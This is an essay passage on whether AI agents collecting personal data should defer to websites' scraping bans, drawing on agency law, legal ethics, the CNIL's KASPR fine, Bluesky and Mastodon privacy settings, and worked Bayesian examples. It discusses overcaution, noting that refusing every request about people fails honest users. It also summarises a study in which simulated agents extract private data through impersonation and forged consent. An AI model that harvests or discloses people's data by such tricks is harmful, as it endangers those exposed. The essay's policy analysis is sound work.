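The law has never treated loyalty as an excuse for harming outsiders. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of American agency law that courts often cite, requires an agent to act loyally for the principal's benefit and comply with "all lawful instructions" (American Law Institute, *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, 2006). According to *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the duty of loyalty addresses the concern that agents will exploit their position. The duty protects the principal from the agent, so it doesn't permit the agent to mistreat anyone else. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) stresses that agency law covers the outsider the agent deals with as well as the principal and the agent, although much of its discussion is about outsiders who make contracts.

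An agent who wrongfully injures an outsider is personally liable, even if the agent was working for somebody else. Business Law Today illustrates this rule, section 7.01 of the Restatement, with a manager who causes a car accident while driving on company business. A textbook published by Saylor Academy adds that an agent remains liable even when the principal ordered the wrongful act. In 2026, New York judges applied the rule to a beauty worker whose customer claimed a facial treatment had injured her. New York Appellate Digest reports that the worker could not escape the lawsuit on the ground that her employer might also be liable.

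By analogy, "my user told me to" would not excuse an AI agent that wronged the runners. But the rule doesn't settle whether copying their profiles wrongs them. Under section 7.02, an agent is liable only for breaching a duty the agent personally owed the outsider. Drivers owe other people on the road a duty of care, but someone who reads a public training log probably owes the runner no comparable duty under American law.

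The Restatement also describes agency as a relationship between persons, in which the agent consents to act. A language model has no money and can't be a defendant, so a runner would have to sue the user, the deployer or the developer. The threat of personal liability gives a human assistant a reason to refuse a harmful order, but an AI agent has no such reason unless a company that could be liable builds one in.

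Tort law suggests that the runners' losses deserve more attention than the fitness site's. According to Business Law Today, some American courts don't let people recover purely financial losses in negligence cases, on the reasoning that the parties could have protected themselves by contract. The site can do this through its terms, but the runners have no contract with the user, and the worst harm they could suffer is physical.

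Lawyers, the usual example of one-sided loyalty, also have duties to outsiders. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 4.4 bars a lawyer from using tactics whose only real purpose is to "embarrass, delay, or burden" an outsider, and from obtaining evidence in ways that violate an outsider's legal rights. It also requires a lawyer who receives a document evidently sent by mistake to promptly tell the sender.

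These duties are limited. The official comment in the Missouri Supreme Court's *Respect for Rights of Third Persons* (1985) puts a client's interests ahead of other people's, but does not let the lawyer disregard other people's rights. The State Bar of Arizona's *ER 4.4 Respect for Rights of Others* likewise says that lawyers don't have to prioritise outsiders over clients. The rule would prohibit very little in the running club's case, since inviting people to a race is a genuine purpose and copying public pages probably violates no right that an American court would enforce.

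The Illinois State Bar Association's *Rule 4.4 Respect for Rights of Third Persons* lists an interpretation of the rule that comes closer to scraping. Under it, lawyers may not put tracking software in emails to other lawyers or clients without each recipient's informed consent. The association thought it unreasonable to expect lawyers to acquire special tools to detect the tracking. It is at least as unreasonable to expect 400 runners to guard against an agent they know nothing about. The Illinois lawyer, however, can more easily ask for consent, because she is already writing to the people who must give it.

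The comparison with lawyers fails mainly because a lawyer can be one-sided without leaving the other party unprotected. The other party in a lawsuit usually has a lawyer too, a judge supervises them both, and a lawyer who breaks the rules can lose her licence. Nobody represents the runners when the agent opens their profiles. If outsiders have some claim on a lawyer even with those protections, they should have a somewhat stronger claim on an agent that works without such protections.

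### Judging the harm without the ban

If the runners' interests matter for their own sake, an agent might do better to consider them directly and ignore the ban. Many bans are broader than privacy requires, covering prices and public announcements as well as profiles. They also leave gaps, because some sites that hold sensitive data have no ban, and some platforms permit harmful collection, as Facebook did.

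The runners didn't choose who wrote the ban, either. Solove and Hartzog point out that individuals don't control the robots.txt file or terms of service of a site that holds their data. They depend on the site to detect scrapers, send letters and go to court. A runner can't exempt her own data from the ban if she would welcome race invitations, or add stricter rules if she wants them.

Solove and Hartzog propose to lawmakers that scraping should not create an unreasonable risk of harm and that its benefits to people and society should outweigh its risks. An agent could adapt these principles. If it applied them to each column of the spreadsheet, it would keep the names and leave out the routes and running times. The original proposal is much stricter, because Solove and Hartzog don't think convenience alone justifies mass scraping of personal data. But they also suggest that lawmakers might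 make exceptions like the European one for household use.

An agent that relies only on its own judgement has very little information. It can't tell which of the 400 runners has a violent former partner, or whether the user is really planning a race. One model may also serve millions of users, so it will repeat a mistake wherever the same kind of request comes up, whereas different human assistants make different mistakes. And the runners didn't choose the agent's developer, any more than they chose the site's lawyers. The ban is a clue from somebody who knows the site, and an agent with so little information has poor reason to ignore it.

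### The ban as evidence

An agent can read a scraping ban as evidence of whether collecting the data would harm the people it describes. Similarly, a walker who finds a "Beware of the bull" sign on a gate learns something about the field even if she doesn't think the farmer has any right to keep her out, though she learns less if she knows that local farmers use the sign to discourage walkers. Reading a ban as evidence is compatible with OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules, which treat text on a web page as information.

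A ban is stronger evidence of harm the more often it appears where collection would be harmful than where it would be harmless. In an example with invented numbers, an agent receives 1,000 requests to collect data from websites, and carrying out 200 of them would harm people on the site. Before the agent checks for a ban, the chance that a request is harmful is 20 percent. Blanket bans, which forbid all scraping, cover 90 percent of the harmful requests but also 60 percent of the harmless ones, because many companies publish them out of habit. Bans specific to members' data cover 50 percent of the harmful requests and only 10 percent of the harmless ones.

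| What the agent knows | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about bans yet | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| There is a blanket ban | 180 | 480 | 27% |
| There is no blanket ban | 20 | 320 | 6% |
| There is a ban specific to member data | 100 | 80 | 56% |
| There is no ban specific to member data | 100 | 720 | 12% |

The last column is the number of harmful requests divided by all the requests in that row. For a blanket ban, that is 180 ÷ (180 + 480), or 27 percent. This is Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability given new evidence. A blanket ban raises the chance of harm only a little because it is just one and a half times as common among harmful requests as among harmless ones. The specific ban is five times as common among harmful requests, so it nearly triples the chance of harm.

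Whether the agent should collect the data depends on how bad the harm would be compared with the benefit. Suppose the harm would be three times as bad as the complete spreadsheet would be good. Collecting the data would then be worthwhile only if the chance of harm was below one in three, so the agent would go ahead despite the blanket ban, at 27 percent, but hold back because of the specific one, at 56 percent.

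Some sites, such as LinkedIn, have both a specific clause about members' data and a blanket ban on bots. The two are rarely independent, since a company careful enough to write the clause will usually have banned bots as well. Multiplying their effects would raise the chance of harm to 65 percent, but that calculation is valid only if they are independent. The agent should therefore rely mostly on the specific clause and give the blanket ban little extra weight.

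The greatest weakness of treating bans as evidence is that companies can change what they write. If agents begin to respect bans that mention members, a shop that wants to stop price comparisons has a reason to mention its members too. If such bans came to cover 50 percent of harmless requests as well as 50 percent of harmful ones, finding one would leave the chance of harm at 20 percent, where it started. Shafiq, Figueira and colleagues argue in *The Hypocrisy of Data Governance* that technology companies already adjust their claims to the audience, boasting to advertisers and customers about how well they control data but saying such control is difficult or impossible when somebody tries to hold them accountable. Agents would therefore have to give more weight to signs that are hard to fake, such as privacy settings that members actually use.

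An agent also shouldn't treat a refusal from the data subject herself as a matter of probability. If a runner writes on her own profile, "Please don't copy my routes", the agent doesn't need to estimate whether she would mind. The runner didn't write the platform's ban, so the agent can only infer from it what she might want.

### Four cases

The four approaches are easiest to compare if we vary separately whether the site bans scraping and whether the data is about people. Suppose an agent is collecting either runners' profiles or shoe prices, from a site that either bans scraping or doesn't.

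| | Defer to the ban | Serve the user | Judge the harm and ignore the ban | Treat the ban as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profiles, with a ban | Leave them | Collect | Depends on the harm | Depends on the harm, with more caution |
| Profiles, no ban | Collect | Collect | Depends on the harm | Depends on the harm, with less caution |
| Prices, with a ban | Leave them | Collect | Collect | Collect |
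| Prices, no ban | Collect | Collect | Collect | Collect |

If the reason for deferring is to protect people, simple deference gives the wrong answer in the middle two rows. It lets the agent copy 400 running routes because the site's operator never thought to forbid it, and it stops the agent from comparing shoe prices, which would expose nobody. Serving the user gives the same answer in every row, whether or not anyone would be exposed.

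Limiting the rule to bans that cover personal data would let the agent collect the shoe prices. But to apply the narrower rule, the agent would have to check what the pages contain and whom they describe, and it would then know most of what it needs to judge the harm directly. The narrower rule also wouldn't protect runners on the site without a ban.

There may be other reasons to respect the shop's ban. The user may have agreed to the shop's terms, or the traffic may slow its pages. Visitors who ignore every refusal might also drive more sites to put their pages behind a login. Solove and Hartzog quote a journalist who called robots.txt "a handshake deal" among the web's pioneers, and agents could easily destroy what is left of it. An agent may give these reasons whatever weight they deserve, but privacy adds nothing to the case for the shop's ban. In the invented example, the pages hold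 no personal data, so collecting shoe prices can't harm data subjects, whatever the ban says.

Collecting the profiles without a ban is harder to rule out, because the table of probabilities puts the chance of harm at only 6 percent when there is no blanket ban. But that calculation started at 20 percent, before the agent knew what kind of data the user wanted. An agent that sees names next to running routes and times might start at, say, 70 percent. With the same invented rates, the absence of a specific ban would lower that to 56 percent, and the absence of a blanket ban to 37 percent. Both are still above one in three, so the agent should not copy the routes.

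When the danger is obvious from the data, an agent will therefore usually reach the same decision whether it judges the harm directly or treats the ban as evidence. The two approaches can lead to different decisions when the danger is uncertain, as with the employer column. Some runners wouldn't care who knew where they worked, while others may have good reason to keep it from strangers, and the agent can't tell them apart. In that case, the agent could reasonably base its decision on a ban specific to members' data.

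## What should the agent do in particular cases?

A scraping ban can decide a close question, such as whether to record where runners work, but other facts usually matter more. An agent can learn most of them from the request and the first few pages it opens:

- How many people the request covers. If one person in a hundred were hiding from somebody (an invented figure), a list of 400 people would have a 98 percent chance of including at least one of them.
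- What kind of information the user wants. A job title tells a stranger much less than the path a woman runs at six in the morning.
- Whether the information leaves the setting where people shared it, for example by moving from a running site to a sales team.
- Whether the agent stores or combines it. A name, an employer and a route may each be harmless on separate pages, but in one row they show where to find someone.
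- What the user plans to do with it.
- Whether the data subject is especially vulnerable, as a child or someone who has left a violent partner would be.
- Whether the user could get the same result in a way that exposes people less.

The number of people whose data would be scraped is easy to check, but it can be a misleading guide to the danger. The most dangerous case below concerns one person, while one of the safest could involve thousands.

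### The race invitation

The running club's user wants 400 people to hear about a race. The agent doesn't need their routes or running times for that, so it should leave that data out whether or not the site bans scraping.

The user also couldn't send the invitation with only a list of names. The agent could write the invitation and ask the club's organiser to send it with a link to a sign-up form. Runners who want to race would enter their names, expected finishing times and, if the race has company teams, their employers. The user would get most of the spreadsheet she asked for, but only for runners who chose to sign up.

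If the organiser doesn't reply, reasonable people could disagree about whether the agent should copy the names alone. Such a list would hardly surprise the members, but the site's ban on copying their data is meant to protect them. Names are of little use here without contact details, so the agent should respect the ban and suggest that the user post the invitation on the club's page. On a site without a ban, it could copy the names, and include the members' employers if the race had company teams.

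The agent should also tell the user what it left out and why. If it left the columns blank without explanation, she might assume that the site didn't have the information. It could say that it hasn't copied the members' routes because the site forbids it and the list could show a stranger where to find people, and that it has drafted a message to the organiser instead. This also lets her correct the agent if it has made a mistake, since she may be the organiser herself, with the club's own membership list on her computer.

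### A landlord or a first date

Suppose a user is about to pay a deposit on a flat and asks the agent whether the landlord is genuine. The agent should help, because the request concerns one person and he wants her money. It can check whether his name matches the property records and whether the flat's photos appear in other listings, but it doesn't need to find out where his children go to school.

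The man a user is meeting for a first date has a stronger claim to privacy because he isn't selling anything, but meeting a stranger is risky enough to justify some checking. If he has given her his full name and job, the agent can look for signs that they are true and for public reports of violence. It should warn her if the results may be about someone else with the same name. It should answer her question without compiling a file on his home, family and past relationships.

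People may reasonably disagree about whether the agent should identify a date who has given only a first name or a nickname. The user would be safer if she knew who he was, but some people on dating apps use nicknames because they are hiding from somebody, and an agent that worked out real names on request would expose them too. The agent should suggest that she ask him for his surname or a video call before they meet, since she would learn something useful without a search even if he refused both.

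A scraping ban changes little in either case. Opening two or three pages about one person isn't bulk collection, and if a site bans all automated access, the user can open the pages herself. Without a ban, the agent should make the same checks and keep to the same limits.

### A lost friend and a former partner

A user asks the agent to find Anna, a friend she last saw in 2009. Most people would be glad to hear from an old friend, so the agent should look for her, but it should be careful about what it passes on. If Anna has a public profile with a message button, the agent can give the user the link, since the button is there for people to contact her. If it finds only a home address on a people-search site, it should withhold the address and offer to help the user write to a mutual friend. A message is little trouble for an honest user, and it lets Anna decide whether to reply. These are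 good reasons to withhold the address, even though some people will find that fussy because phone books printed addresses for decades. A ban on bulk copying has almost no bearing on a search for one friend, so the agent should do the same with or without one.

If a man asks for his former partner's new address after she has cut contact, the agent should not help him find her. He wants only one fact about one person, but disclosing it could get her killed, as disclosing Amy Boyer's workplace did. By cutting contact, she has also made her wishes clearer than any platform could on her behalf. The agent should refuse even if every site it would search permits scraping. If he needs to reach her about child support or a court case, it can suggest a lawyer, who may be able to contact her without giving him the address.

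The same request is harder to judge when it comes from a woman who wants to know whether a violent former partner has moved near her. Reasonable people might want the agent to help her, but it can't distinguish her from a violent man who tells the same story. A domestic violence service can talk to her at length and help her plan for her safety, so the agent should offer to put her in touch with one.

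A violent man could also claim to be looking for an old friend. In *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation*, Zhang and Yang (2025) simulated agents trying to extract private information from other agents. As the attacks improved, they moved from direct requests to impersonation and forged consent, and the strongest defences involved strict identity checks. An agent searching the web for Anna has a harder job, because even proof of the user's identity wouldn't show whether Anna wants to hear from that user.

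The agent can still choose a form of help that does limited damage if the story is false. A message through a mutual friend gives an honest user most of what she wants without revealing Anna's address to a violent man. The message could frighten Anna, though, and a profile link might reveal which town she lives in. If anything in the conversation suggests that Anna ended the friendship or is afraid of the user, the agent should stop helping.

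### 2,000 engineers

A recruiter asks the agent for the names, employers, skills and email addresses of 2,000 engineers on LinkedIn. Many people join LinkedIn partly so that employers can find them, which supports her request, but the email addresses are the main problem.

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined a company called KASPR €240,000 in December 2024 for a similar but much larger collection. According to the CNIL's *Data scraping* (2024), KASPR sold a browser extension that gave customers the contact details of people whose LinkedIn profiles they visited. Its database held about 160 million contacts, including details that members had chosen to show only to their connections and their connections' connections. The CNIL ruled that collecting those restricted details was unlawful. It treated details that members had left visible to everyone as lawfully collected, although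 LinkedIn bans scraping those too, so the members' choices mattered more in this case than the platform's ban.

The CNIL ordered KASPR to delete the restricted details or, if it couldn't identify them, to inform the people concerned. The CNIL's *Closure of the order issued against KASPR* (2026) records that KASPR deleted its entire database and stopped collecting data from LinkedIn. The recruiter's agent could create the same problem on a smaller scale. While signed in to her account, it would see some email addresses that engineers share only with their connections, and once it had copied them into a spreadsheet, nobody could tell which addresses were restricted.

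The agent should therefore leave out the email addresses. It should also not copy the profiles, because LinkedIn bans this, but it can help the recruiter write a search and a message to use in LinkedIn's own tools. LinkedIn profits from this arrangement. The engineers benefit too, because they can ignore a message, and a profile they later hide won't remain in her file. She may not need 2,000 profiles anyway. If she can interview only 20 people, she could start with 100 engineers who say on their profiles that they are looking for work.

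On a professional site without a ban, the agent could reasonably list names, job titles and skills for a particular vacancy, and the recruiter should delete the list once she has filled the job. The CNIL also faulted KASPR for restarting a five-year retention period whenever someone's details changed. Reasonable people disagree about this case. Recruiters have always kept lists of promising candidates, but an engineer who wants to hear about jobs hasn't necessarily agreed to be in every recruiter's file.

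### Counting job titles

A user who wants to know how many members of a site are nurses or teachers doesn't need their names. The agent can read each profile, add one to a tally and keep nothing else. It should merge rare jobs into larger groups, because readers could identify a small town's only lighthouse keeper from a table almost as easily as from his profile.

The agent may also need far fewer profiles than the user expects. A random sample of 400 will usually estimate the share of members with a given job to within about five percentage points, even if the site has a million members. Sampling reduces both the load on the site and the number of people whose pages the agent opens.

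Researchers already do similar work with language models. *AI and Mathematical Work on Mastodon* (Uchiba and Miyazaki, 2026) studied what mathematicians write about AI on Mastodon, a social network of independently run servers. The researchers recorded 679,126 accounts from the opt-in directories of two servers and filtered them by simple rules. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then assessed the remaining profiles for evidence of mathematical research or study, which left 1,002 accounts. The published paper gives totals, without usernames or word-for-word quotations. But the researchers kept an archive with identifiers that could link the records back to the accounts. They have some reason to, since other scientists may question their results. Someone who only wants a count of nurses has no such reason, so her agent should discard the names as it goes.

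If the site has no ban, the agent should do the count. If the site bans scraping "to protect our members", that reason barely applies to a tally, and the agent could count a sample after telling the user about the ban. She might still prefer to ask the site for its own totals, perhaps to avoid losing her account. Someone could reasonably object that the profiles pass through the agent provider's servers even if the agent keeps no names, and that members can't check what happens to their data there.

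### Preferences that people set themselves

An agent would have less need to interpret a platform's ban if people could state how others may use their data. LinkedIn's visibility settings partly allow this by letting members choose who can see information such as their email address. LinkedIn hides the information from everyone else, so an agent complies without having to read the settings. But members can't use these settings to specify whether someone who can see their email address may copy it.

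In March 2025 Bluesky, a social network whose posts are all technically public, proposed something closer to a personal scraping ban. The newsletter Fediverse Report describes how each user could allow or refuse four kinds of reuse: generative AI, bulk datasets, public archiving, and bridging (copying posts to other networks). Like robots.txt, these "user intents" would rely on voluntary compliance. BusinessGhana's *Bluesky users debate plans around user data and AI training* reported that some users were alarmed because they saw the proposal as a retreat from Bluesky's promise not to train AI on their posts. The writer Molly White defended it as a way to express consent about scraping that was already happening. But she also argued that scrapers had ignored robots.txt and wouldn't respect these preferences without some form of enforcement.

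The proposal would leave each preference undefined until the user chose one. As Fediverse Report points out, most people never change a default, so the organisations that want the data would usually decide for themselves. If a runner had made no choice, an agent would again have to judge the harm.

Bluesky doesn't appear to have launched user intents. Its *AT Protocol Roadmap (Spring 2026)* (2026) leaves them out and prioritizes non-public data with access controls. Around April 2026, a developer who writes as ngerakines published a draft with finer categories. It separates training a model on someone's posts from having a model read them to answer a question, which is closer to what an agent does. At the time, the draft lacked a settings screen and a working example of software that reads the preferences.

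In September 2026, Bluesky introduced a narrower setting that lets people ask apps not to recommend their posts to strangers. Ray (2026), in *Using the Content Visibility Declaration*, advises developers to consider whether a person wants to appear in a feed and how far beyond their own network it would carry their posts. An agent could likewise ask whether a person wants to appear in a spreadsheet. The question about reach is less useful there because it concerns unwanted popularity, and a runner may be in more danger from a single reader than from a large audience.

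Another Bluesky setting hides a person's posts from visitors who haven't logged in. According to Bluesky's *Visibility preferences*, the setting also labels the account, and other apps can honour that label. The posts remain technically public, so an agent could still fetch them through an app that ignores the label.

Mastodon has gone further. Since version 4.2.0, its "indexable" setting has recorded whether a person agrees to let others search her public posts. Claire (2023), in *FEP-5feb*, specified that software should treat a missing answer as a refusal, which protects people who never open their settings. A separate setting asks outside search engines not to index a profile, but Fedi.Tips explains in *Hiding your Mastodon posts and profile from search engines* that this indexing is allowed by default.

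An account can be set to allow indexing without its owner having chosen that. Fedi.Tips' *How do I opt into full text search on Mastodon?* tells users that search is off unless they turn it on, but many servers enable it for everyone, according to Connected Places' *FR#154*, a newsletter on decentralised networks. Holos Discover, a search engine, included only accounts marked as indexable and promptly removed deleted posts. It shut down in February 2026 after people pointed out that many of those accounts' owners had never chosen the setting. An agent should therefore give more weight to a setting that forbids indexing than to one that allows it, because respecting a refusal exposes nobody, even if it too was only a default.

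Users' reasons for choosing a privacy setting matter too. In the hiQ case, the judges gave LinkedIn's "Do Not Broadcast" setting little weight because nobody had shown why members used it. In a small survey, Mastodon (2026) asked its users why they limited who saw their posts. Of the 63 people who explained, 16 wanted to avoid cluttering other people's feeds, nine wanted to protect sensitive personal information, and only about three mentioned crawlers or search. The respondents were volunteers, so the proportions may not hold for other users, but the answers suggest that many people who restrict a post aren't thinking about scrapers.

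There is little public evidence that AI agents check any of the advisory settings. The Bluesky label and the Mastodon flag are stored in account data that an agent reading ordinary web pages may never open, so developers would have to tell their agents to look for them.

### The cost of refusing too often

An agent that refused every request about other people would fail a tenant who is about to send a deposit to a fraudster. It would also teach users to hide their reasons or switch to a tool that doesn't check them. Something similar may have happened on Mastodon and connected networks, where Connected Places argues that people have often treated careful search projects like careless ones. The search project Holos Discover closed, but about half a dozen ways to harvest the same posts remain, and none offers an opt-out.

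Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of every 1,000 people who ask an agent to find an old friend mean harm. Refusing all 1,000 would disappoint 990 honest users, and some of the other ten would find the address by hand. If the agent offers to help with a message instead, it can satisfy most of the 990 without giving the ten an address. The agent therefore need not refuse most requests outright, though it should still refuse a man looking for a former partner who has cut contact.
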